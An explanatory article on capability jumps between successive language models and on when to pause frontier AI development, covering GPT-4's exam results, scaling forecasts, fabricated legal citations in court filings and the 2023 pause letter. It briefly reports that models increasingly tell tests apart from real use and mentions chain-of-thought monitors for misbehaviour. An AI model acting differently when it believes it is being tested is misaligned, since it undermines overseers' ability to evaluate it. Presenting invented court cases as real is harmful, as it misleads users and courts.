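# Capability jumps between successive language models and the decision when to pause development

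## What a jump between models is, and what a pause would stop

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of examples. They are the core of products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. New models have repeatedly shown abilities that their predecessors lacked. The best-known case is GPT-4, which in March 2023 drafted legal documents, scored well on exams and wrote code from a sketch. The most recent cases, in 2026, involve mathematics and hacking. Each time, people inside and outside the companies have asked whether developers should train the next model. The question is about frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability at the time. A clear answer requires defining what counts as a jump and which activity would stop.

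### From raw data to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, comes next. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when its predictions are wrong, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet refined into a good assistant.

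Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Next they connect it to other software, including filters for harmful content, web search, and tools that let it act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. They then deploy the model, either internally for the company's own staff, who sometimes use it to develop its successors, or in a release to customers or the public. The difference matters for any pause. After deployment, developers continue to update the model without repeating pretraining.

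In practice the stages overlap. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay of November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a simpler sequence in which developers build a large computer, use it to pretrain a model, then draw out the model's latent abilities by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On this account new abilities originate in pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in late 2025, finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, which lets "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. The two accounts are compatible, since an ability can lie unused in a base model until post-training makes it reliable. But Pachocki's account suggests that stopping pretraining would prevent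 more new abilities than the report's account does.

### What a generation is now

Version numbers used to roughly indicate a model's scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*, treated each major GPT number as "a 100x increment". According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, each GPT model up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times the size of the one before. GPT-5 broke the pattern in the summer of 2025. Transformer reports that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it took less computing power to pretrain than GPT-4.5.

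Version numbers have since become even harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, six weeks after GPT-5.4. According to *A week of new models*, in the newsletter AI Central, it was the first base model OpenAI had trained from scratch since GPT-4.5, and the 5.x versions in between came from further post-training on one base. A chart OpenAI published in November fits this account poorly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets it as showing better pretraining from GPT-5.3 onwards. Outsiders usually cannot tell from a model's name whether it comes from a new pretraining run, a new round of post-training or something in between.

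Releases also come much faster. GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score, for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, as The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The steps from one top model to the next have become quicker and smaller. Comparing each model only with the one before it will therefore show fewer dramatic differences than in 2023, even if progress over a year is larger.

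### Three senses of "jump"

In everyday use, a jump is a large difference between two releases. Epoch AI used this sense when it compared the benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements in both, on the tests people cared about at the time. The size of a jump depends on which two models one compares and how long the developer waited between them.

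A jump can also be a departure from trend. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for abrupt progress across the history of technology, measures each case by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) lists ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. GPT-5 was unremarkable by this standard, at least in mathematics, where Wildeford's *GPT-5* judged its advance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, to be in line with the trend. This is consistent with Epoch AI's comparison, because GPT-5 came more than two years after GPT-4, with many models in between.

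The trend can change without any single release standing out. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. By its figures, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score rises about two points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty about a single model. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o1, for example, ran from 140.9 to 143.7. An ordinary release is therefore hard to distinguish from its predecessor on the index alone, and a modest departure from the trend may take several releases to confirm.

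Lastly, a jump can be a surprise, but only if somebody made a forecast. Developers can predict a model's prediction error before training it, which the GPT-4.5 team, in Lockwood's notes, counts among the defining features of the GPT models. What a model with that error will be able to do is harder to predict, and OpenAI's essay concedes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones did not predict it, though they dispute how often this happens. The narrower term "capability jump" covers both departures from trend and surprises. It means a gain between successive models that is larger than the earlier trend, or the models' developers, led people to expect.

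A release can be a jump in one sense but not in another. Suppose, for example, that scores on some index have long risen by one point a month, and that forecasters publish a prediction before each release.

| Model | Months since A | Score | Gain on the model before | Score on the old trend | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| B | 2 | 102 | 2 | 102 | 102 |
| C | 4 | 104 | 2 | 104 | 104 |
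| D | 16 | 116 | 12 | 116 | 110 |
| E | 18 | 118 | 2 | 118 | 118 |
| F | 20 | 127 | 9 | 120 | 127 |

Model D makes the largest gain in the series, and headlines would call it a leap, but it is exactly on trend because a year had passed since the previous release. It still surprises forecasters, who took the long silence as a sign of trouble. Model F gains less than D but lands seven points above the trend line, which equals seven months of progress at the old rate. This surprises nobody, because the forecasters knew the developer had just opened a much larger data centre. Model E is unremarkable in every column, but it may be the release that matters most if it can break into computer networks and the index contains no hacking tasks.

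Real indices also hide differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, leads the Epoch index with 166 points against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the score by field. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Whether Astra was a jump therefore depends partly on the field.

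### What a developer can stop, and what keeps running

A pause is a temporary stop, and developers have applied the word to quite different activities.

The most visible target of a pause is pretraining. Sambad English reports in *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* that in November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while smaller research projects continued. Such a pause still allows post-training of existing base models, which can bring much of the progress. thezvi infers from OpenAI's chart that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, though he notes a worry that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement.

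Postponing a training run can also free chips for experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week delay to pretraining during which research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low and favours a much broader pause. The estimate comes from a model of future progress rather than from observation.

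A developer can stop post-training while data preparation, pretraining and experiments on other models continue and customers keep using existing products. In August 2026 OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models that it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. A developer can also withhold tools from a finished model, so that it can still answer questions but cannot act on other computer systems by itself.

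Limits on internal use apply once a model exists. Anthropic restricted internal use of one model while testing continued. It also announced a trial of a 14-day waiting period after training, during which staff may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Staff continue to work on the successor during this period with the help of older models. The new model's weights already exist, so someone could steal them.

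Stopping a release keeps a model from customers but may change little inside the company. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI gave up releasing Astra's successor in September 2026 after the model did worse in safety tests. A company can still use a model it doesn't release. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 and did not release it, but used it to produce training data and help score outputs for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* attributes the decision not to release Opus to cost, not safety. Still, some of the withheld model's ability reached the public through Sonnet. For open-weight models, a stop is certain to work only before release, because anyone can download the weights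 and the developer cannot recall them.

Some proposals apply to more than one stage. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research and development, which would limit both experiments and training but leave chips free to serve customers. A pause by one company would not stop its competitors. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading American companies are often a few months apart, and that American and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months apart.

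Amodei does not use the word "pause" for what he wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models more slowly, and adds that "progress will still seem fast". This is pacing, which slows gains in capability without ending development. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and announced the pretraining delay. These positions are consistent if "pausing" there means pausing all development and the delay concerns one activity. A reader who sees only the headline that a company has paused cannot tell whether it has paused all development or one activity.

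### A measure, a trigger and a condition for resuming

To decide on a pause, people need a way to tell when to begin and end it. Hindustan Times quotes Pachocki in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* as wanting an industry standard with a first limit on development, a metric that every company can track, and a statement of "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it".

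The measure has to track the activity that a pause would stop. Pachocki proposes log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), where lower is better. It follows pretraining closely, but chain-of-thought reasoning raises ability without lowering log-perplexity. This weakness is acknowledged in the essay, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Tests of the finished system's abilities pick up gains from both kinds of training, but they come later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test results before deployment do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

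The trigger is the reading or event that starts the pause. It is often a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A model can cross a threshold without a jump, as model D in the invented series does when it passes 115 on schedule. A departure from trend changes how much time is available. At the old rate, a model would have reached a threshold of 125 in month 25, but model F passes it in month 20, so a safety team that had planned by the trend loses five months. An accident can also be a trigger. By Amodei's account, Anthropic made its November delay because it had raised its own safety and security standards and wanted time to meet them, not because of an incident or a credible concern about one.

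Conditions for resuming vary most in how well an outsider could check them. Pachocki suggests a technical milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI tied its two-week pause in August to securing its research environments and extending its monitoring. Anthropic named January and said that it would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by then, so the company itself decides whether progress is sufficient. A date is the easiest condition to verify, but it arrives whether or not the work is done. A milestone without a date avoids that problem, but nobody can say beforehand how long the pause will last.

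## From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4: legal drafting, exams and code from a sketch

Anyone who wants to tie a pause to a model's abilities has to judge those abilities soon after they appear. The public first had to do this on a large scale with GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, only a few months after people began using GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT. By the end of March, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training any stronger model. The evidence at that point was a handful of demonstrations, a table of exam results and OpenAI's account of what it had predicted.

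### What people saw at the launch

In a memorable OpenAI video demonstration, the presenter uploaded a hand-drawn sketch of a website, GPT-4 wrote the code, and the presenter pasted it into a preview that showed a working page. This took minutes, according to Kelly's CNN report on the launch, *5 jaw-dropping things GPT-4 can do that ChatGPT couldn't*. Some early users with little or no coding experience recreated Pong, Tetris and Snake by following the model's step-by-step instructions.

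The sketch demonstration combined image input with better coding. Image input was new, so there was no earlier score to compare it with. For coding, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a pass rate of 67% on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, against 48% for GPT-3.5. On problems from the practice site Leetcode, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy ones (GPT-3.5 solved 12) but only 3 of 45 hard ones (GPT-3.5 solved none). Both models ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. A simple web page is probably near the easy end of that range, where the gain was largest. Outsiders could not check the demonstration because OpenAI had not yet opened the image feature to users.

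The legal example came from Joshua Browder, head of DoNotPay, which sells a legal-services chatbot. His company was still building "one click lawsuits" against robocallers, in which software would transcribe an unwanted call and generate a 1,000-word lawsuit. Browder, who had a commercial interest in the product, tweeted that GPT-3.5 "was not good enough" for this but that GPT-4 handled it "extremely well".

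The exams looked more solid, because they came with numbers. OpenAI did no special training for them. Where the training data contained some of an exam's questions, it ran the exam again without those questions and reported the lower score. A selection from the results:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
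| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |

A percentile is the share of human test-takers who score lower. The gains were very uneven. GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3.5 at calculus and biology, no better at the writing exams, and slightly worse on one mathematics contest. In ordinary use the difference was smaller than the bar exam result suggests. Human raters compared the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts and preferred GPT-4's on 70% of them.

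OpenAI attributes the exam results mostly to pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, the base model did as well on average as the post-trained one. This is consistent with Pachocki's later account of where new abilities come from. Post-training did make GPT-4 more resistant to common misconceptions. However, the base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, and post-training made that match noticeably worse.

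### The bar exam, from failure to pass

Most American states use the Uniform Bar Exam to license lawyers. Half the score comes from a 200-question multiple-choice test, and the rest from essays and practical writing tasks. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested a version of GPT-3.5 on only the multiple-choice half, using an official practice exam. They tried seven ways of phrasing the request and ran 107 sample exams. The model did best when asked to rank its top three answers.

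With that method, GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, students average 68%, and passing requires roughly 58–62%. Its scores ranged from 63% in evidence, where students average 65%, to 35% in criminal law, where they average 71%. Further training on 200 practice questions made the model perform worse.

When GPT-3.5 ranked its answers, the correct one was among its first two choices 71% of the time and among its first three 88% of the time, compared with 50% and 75% by chance. A model that often ranks the right answer second could pass by getting only somewhat better at telling the top choices apart. Bommarito and Katz, who had not expected even this much from GPT-3.5, thought it "quite possible" that a language model would pass within 0 to 18 months, partly because of anecdotal evidence about GPT-4. Outsiders without access to such evidence would have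 had less basis for the forecast.

GPT-4 passed about ten weeks later. Katz and Bommarito ran the test with two more colleagues, and their paper came out on launch day as part of OpenAI's event, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*. One of the new co-authors was Pablo Arredondo, whom Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) identifies as a co-founder of the legal technology company Casetext. So the launch's best-known result that looked independent came from OpenAI's collaborators, one of whom had a commercial interest in legal AI.

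This time the researchers gave the model the whole exam. The published version of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 beat both earlier models and human test-takers on the multiple-choice half, with about 76% accuracy. It averaged 4.2 points out of 6 on the essays and practical tasks. Katz and colleagues put its total at about 297 points, one fewer than in OpenAI's table. States set their own pass marks, and GPT-4's score was above both the most common one, 270, and Arizona's 273, which ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* describes as a high threshold.

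### Ninetieth percentile of whom?

GPT-4's pass on the bar exam got less attention than the claim that it had scored in the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of that figure. OpenAI's report doesn't give one, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. A footnote in the early draft by Katz and colleagues mentions a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration". The best-known such charts come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

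But most people sit the exam in July, after law school, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower than first-time takers. The median in the February chart is about 264 points, against 282 in July, so the same 298 points beat a larger share of the February group. On the latest July chart available to Martínez, GPT-4 falls to about the 68th percentile.

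Even in July, roughly 23% of candidates nationally are repeaters. To exclude them, Martínez estimated the distribution of first-time takers' scores, assuming it was normal. Official data give first-timers a mean of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the essays to match, so he doubled this to get a mean total of 287.6. He calculated the standard deviation, σ, from New York's pass rate with the formula σ = (x − μ) / z, where x is the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to the share of candidates who failed. On this distribution, GPT-4's score, about ten points above the mean, is at the 62nd percentile.

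He then dropped everyone below the pass mark, to compare GPT-4 only with people who could go on to practise. The effect is easy to check by hand. Out of 100 first-time takers, about 31 score below 270 and about 62 score below GPT-4. That leaves 69 who pass, of whom GPT-4 beats 31, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its text and tables give 45%, which fits this arithmetic.)

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5, whole exam | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, essays |
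|---|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | 2nd | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 0 | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Every row uses the same answers and the same score, and the right row to use depends on the question. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that first-timers are the fairest comparison in general, but that those who passed are the fairest if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. The essays matter most for a comparison with lawyers, since writing is closer to a lawyer's work than choosing among four answers. On the essays, GPT-4 beat only about one in seven of the people who passed.

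Martínez also checked whether GPT-4's score of 298 was justified. He repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6%, against 75.7% in the original. With the same model, accuracy fell to 70.9% when the prompt simply asked for an answer and rose to 79.5% when it included worked examples and careful instructions. Among first-time takers, those two scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles on this half of the exam.

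The essay score is less certain. Official graders train together, use a detailed rubric and calibrate their marks on 30 sample essays without knowing who wrote them. Katz and colleagues, who are lawyers but reported no training as bar examiners, compared GPT-4's essays with good answers that Maryland had published without scores. They did not grade blind at first, but later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers. These flaws do not show that the score was too high.

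VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. He seems to be right about the percentile, because a chart dominated by people who have already failed is a poor guide to test-takers in general. But his criticism does little to cast doubt on the pass itself. With 158 points from the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 needed only 112 of 200 on the essays to reach 270, and by his own figures fewer than 5% of first-time takers score that low.

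GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 also appears in Martínez's percentiles. OpenAI's percentiles showed a rise of 80 points, and Martínez's show 67, 60 or 45, depending on the comparison group. The exam score itself rose by 85 points in every case. Percentiles exaggerate a gain like this because human scores cluster in the middle, so a moderate number of extra correct answers moves a model past many people. Here, going from about 50% to 76% on the multiple-choice half took the model from behind nearly everyone to ahead of most.

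### What OpenAI had predicted from smaller runs

OpenAI knew part of the outcome of GPT-4's training in advance. A training run that large is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company's engineers needed small runs to behave like large ones. They tested this in two ways.

First they predicted the final loss (another name for log-perplexity) on a sample of OpenAI's internal code that was not in the training data. The engineers fitted a curve to models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4:

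L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power, L(C) is the loss, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small runs. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls toward a floor of c as C grows. In an invented example, runs at a hundred-thousandth, a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the full size have losses of 2.12, 1.80 and 1.56. These losses fit a floor of 1.00, with each tenfold increase in computing power reducing the excess above the floor by about 29%. Three more tenfold increases give a predicted loss of 1.20 for the full run. OpenAI made its real prediction shortly after training began, without using partial results, and the finished model matched it closely.

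A loss of 1.20 says little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also tried to predict the HumanEval pass rate, this time from models with up to 1,000 times less computing power. The relation it found was

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

where E_P is the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. As C grows the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, which means that the pass rate climbs towards 100%. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. It reports very accurate results for the third-easiest group and almost equally good ones for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

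This method cannot forecast emergent abilities, which small models lack altogether, and this seriously limits its use as a warning. If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every model in the series solved at least once, given enough attempts. For those problems, it can forecast how quickly a weak ability will become reliable.

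Extrapolation can also predict the wrong direction of change. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which models judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse. GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gives this as an example of abilities that "remain hard to predict". It describes predicting loss and coding performance, but reports no advance forecast for the bar exam, legal drafting or reading images. The company said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before future large training runs, and hoped others would do the same.

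### Legal drafting in real courts

Two weeks before GPT-4 came out, a New York lawyer relied on ChatGPT in a lawsuit. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers filed a reply that cited several court decisions in his favour, and Avianca's lawyers could not find most of them.

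*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes a legal filing that cited nonexistent court decisions. Steven Schwartz had done the research with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without looking up any of the cases. When the court demanded copies, the two lawyers submitted excerpts. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real judges, used a docket number from an unrelated case and cited other decisions that did not exist. The judge called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had searched for the full text and failed to find it. He testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. The judge sanctioned both lawyers and their firm, mainly because they had stood by the fake cases after the court questioned them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

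ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time of the filing, so *Mata v. Avianca* is not evidence against GPT-4. The case shows that a document can look like legal work without being reliable enough for a court. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, but OpenAI warned that it still "hallucinated", that is, presented invented facts as true.

The publicity did not stop the practice either. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Willison (2025), who had hoped the Mata story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, counted 116 cases in it in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 by the end of that year, and a blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026),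 gives 1,545 for early June 2026. Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) has the latest count, more than 2,000 decisions on 17 November 2026. Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

Charlotin counts only decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so the count can't show whether the error rate is rising. It leaves out filings that nobody caught, and nobody knows how many accurate filings used AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. With use growing this quickly, courts may well be seeing more invented cases in total even if the models produce fewer per brief. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions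 of real ones and 20% were false quotations.

AI review may do little to catch false citations in a legal brief. In a New York trademark dispute, a defence lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist. After two more filings with false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client in February 2026, and in October ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

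### Where the three abilities stand in 2026

AI now routinely drafts legal documents, but people still have to check them. Tools that look up real documents before answering are less likely to make things up, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such legal research systems. The strongest models of 2026 may do better, but their remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the best models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. A lawyer who knows the case might notice a needless concession, which a citation checker will not.

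The bar exam once made headlines as a test of language models, but it is now routine. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of frontier models, includes 608 multiple-choice bar exam questions in a wider set of legal tests. With careful prompting, GPT-4 already answered nearly 80% of the exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, so this half of the exam can do little to distinguish the much stronger models that followed. In another test from the set, the model must decide whether a cited passage directly supports, indirectly supports or contradicts a statement in a court opinion. GPT-4 scored only 0.41, where 1 is perfect and random answers get about 0.3. A model could therefore do well on the bar exam and be barely better than chance at a basic part of legal research.

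The 2023 demonstration of code from a sketch left no score to update. It was a single success, so it gives no success rate, and it did not test whether the page could be maintained or extended. Comparisons have since moved to larger tasks that models carry out as agents. For example, the software engineering scores in Lee's breakdown of the Epoch index cover much more than a web page and, unlike the demonstration, rest on repeatable tests.

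### What was real, overstated and foreseen

GPT-4 did pass the bar exam, scoring 85 points higher than GPT-3.5. It was also better at coding and could now read images. However, its reported 90th-percentile rank was overstated, and its exam results were taken as stronger evidence of legal competence than they were. OpenAI itself had cautioned that GPT-4 was less capable than humans in many real-world situations. Turning a sketch into code was a real ability, but it was little evidence of how well the model could program, given its results on harder problems.

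Forecasters had predicted more of this than the public reaction suggested. OpenAI had predicted the loss and much of the coding result, and Bommarito and Katz had publicly predicted a pass. By the definitions used earlier, GPT-4's bar exam result was a very large difference between releases but only a partial surprise. The essay results were closer to a full surprise, since Bommarito and Katz had not yet tested any model on the essays.

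The record is a weaker basis for deciding on a pause. The public forecast gave a range of 18 months, and the pass came almost at its start, so anyone who had planned for the middle of the range would have been more than six months late. The correction, Martínez's re-evaluation, appeared in a journal in March 2024, a year after the launch and long after the six-month pause requested in the open letter would have ended.

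## The March 2023 call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) after GPT-4's release. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after the release, and reached the press a week later. By then more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count has since passed 31,000.

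### What the signatories asked for

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The request covered only training, so companies could keep selling and refining GPT-4, and the signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general. An early draft of the letter described GPT-5 as already in training, but the final version does not. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company was not training GPT-5 at the time (*In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*).

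Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the signatories did not define "powerful". Two days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring it by the total computing power used in a training run. The pause would apply above some threshold, but the institute gave no figure.

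The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but the signatories named no inspector and no method of inspection. They wanted independent outside experts to audit and oversee the shared safety protocols that laboratories and experts would write during the pause, not to check the pause itself. If the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". Wired considered such government action unlikely within six months.

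The letter set a minimum pause of six months but no condition for resuming. Its protocols were meant to make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it did not require them to be in place before training resumed. A laboratory that waited six months and then began training a larger model without any protocol would have met the central request. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme that includes a condition for resuming. All frontier developers would pause certain activities whenever one of them discovered sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, and would resume only after someone had analysed those capabilities and adequate precautions were in place.

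### From GPT-4's abilities to a pause

The signatories started from the claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". They cited OpenAI's technical report and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on early experiments with GPT-4. The claim is fair for many exams, but GPT-4 did much worse on harder programming problems and on the bar exam's essays.

The signatories expected larger models to be stronger still and "unpredictable", with emergent capabilities. OpenAI had partly conceded this in its GPT-4 report.

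The letter claimed that advanced AI systems carry profound risks, from automated propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation. Some critics who also worried about AI disagreed with this account of the risks. The linguist Emily Bender answered that the harms had never been about "too powerful A.I." and pointed to concentrated power and damage to the information ecosystem. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter would feed hype and make existing harms harder to tackle. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, replied that it cared about present harms too and that people could hold both concerns. Peter Stone of the University of Texas signed although he was not personally worried about existential dangers. He thought people had barely had time to explore the uses and misuses of ChatGPT before GPT-4 replaced it.

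Stone's reason is a version of the letter's next premise, that preparation was falling behind. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety after training it. That was substantial work on one model, but it fell short of the shared, externally audited standards the signatories wanted. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to seek independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories answered, "That point is now." They gave little evidence for that timing beyond GPT-4 itself.

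The claims about GPT-4 justify a pause only when combined with a rule about the burden of proof, so someone could accept them all and still oppose a pause. The signatories held that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which makes uncertainty a reason to stop. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher who called the moratorium "a terrible idea", gave more weight to the benefits a delay would hold back, since he saw AI already helping people in education, healthcare and food.

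Finally, the pause had to be able to improve matters. The institute's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Scientists had halted certain experiments, and the conference prohibited some and set rules for resuming others. The 2023 letter contained no such agreement on what could resume.

### Six months to do what?

The journalist Kelsey Piper raised this problem within days in *Is it time for a pause?* (2023), an essay for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. She was sympathetic to the letter and thought that the six months could "change everything" if people used them to set binding standards and build good tests for dangerous abilities. If laboratories simply went back to work afterward, the public might conclude that the pause had been for show. She preferred to require outside audits of each new generation of models, partly because pauses are hard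 to enforce.

Amodei was harsher in his September 2026 essay, which proposed slowing capability gains. He wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment (whether a system reliably pursues the goals its developers intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine" by comparison and thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

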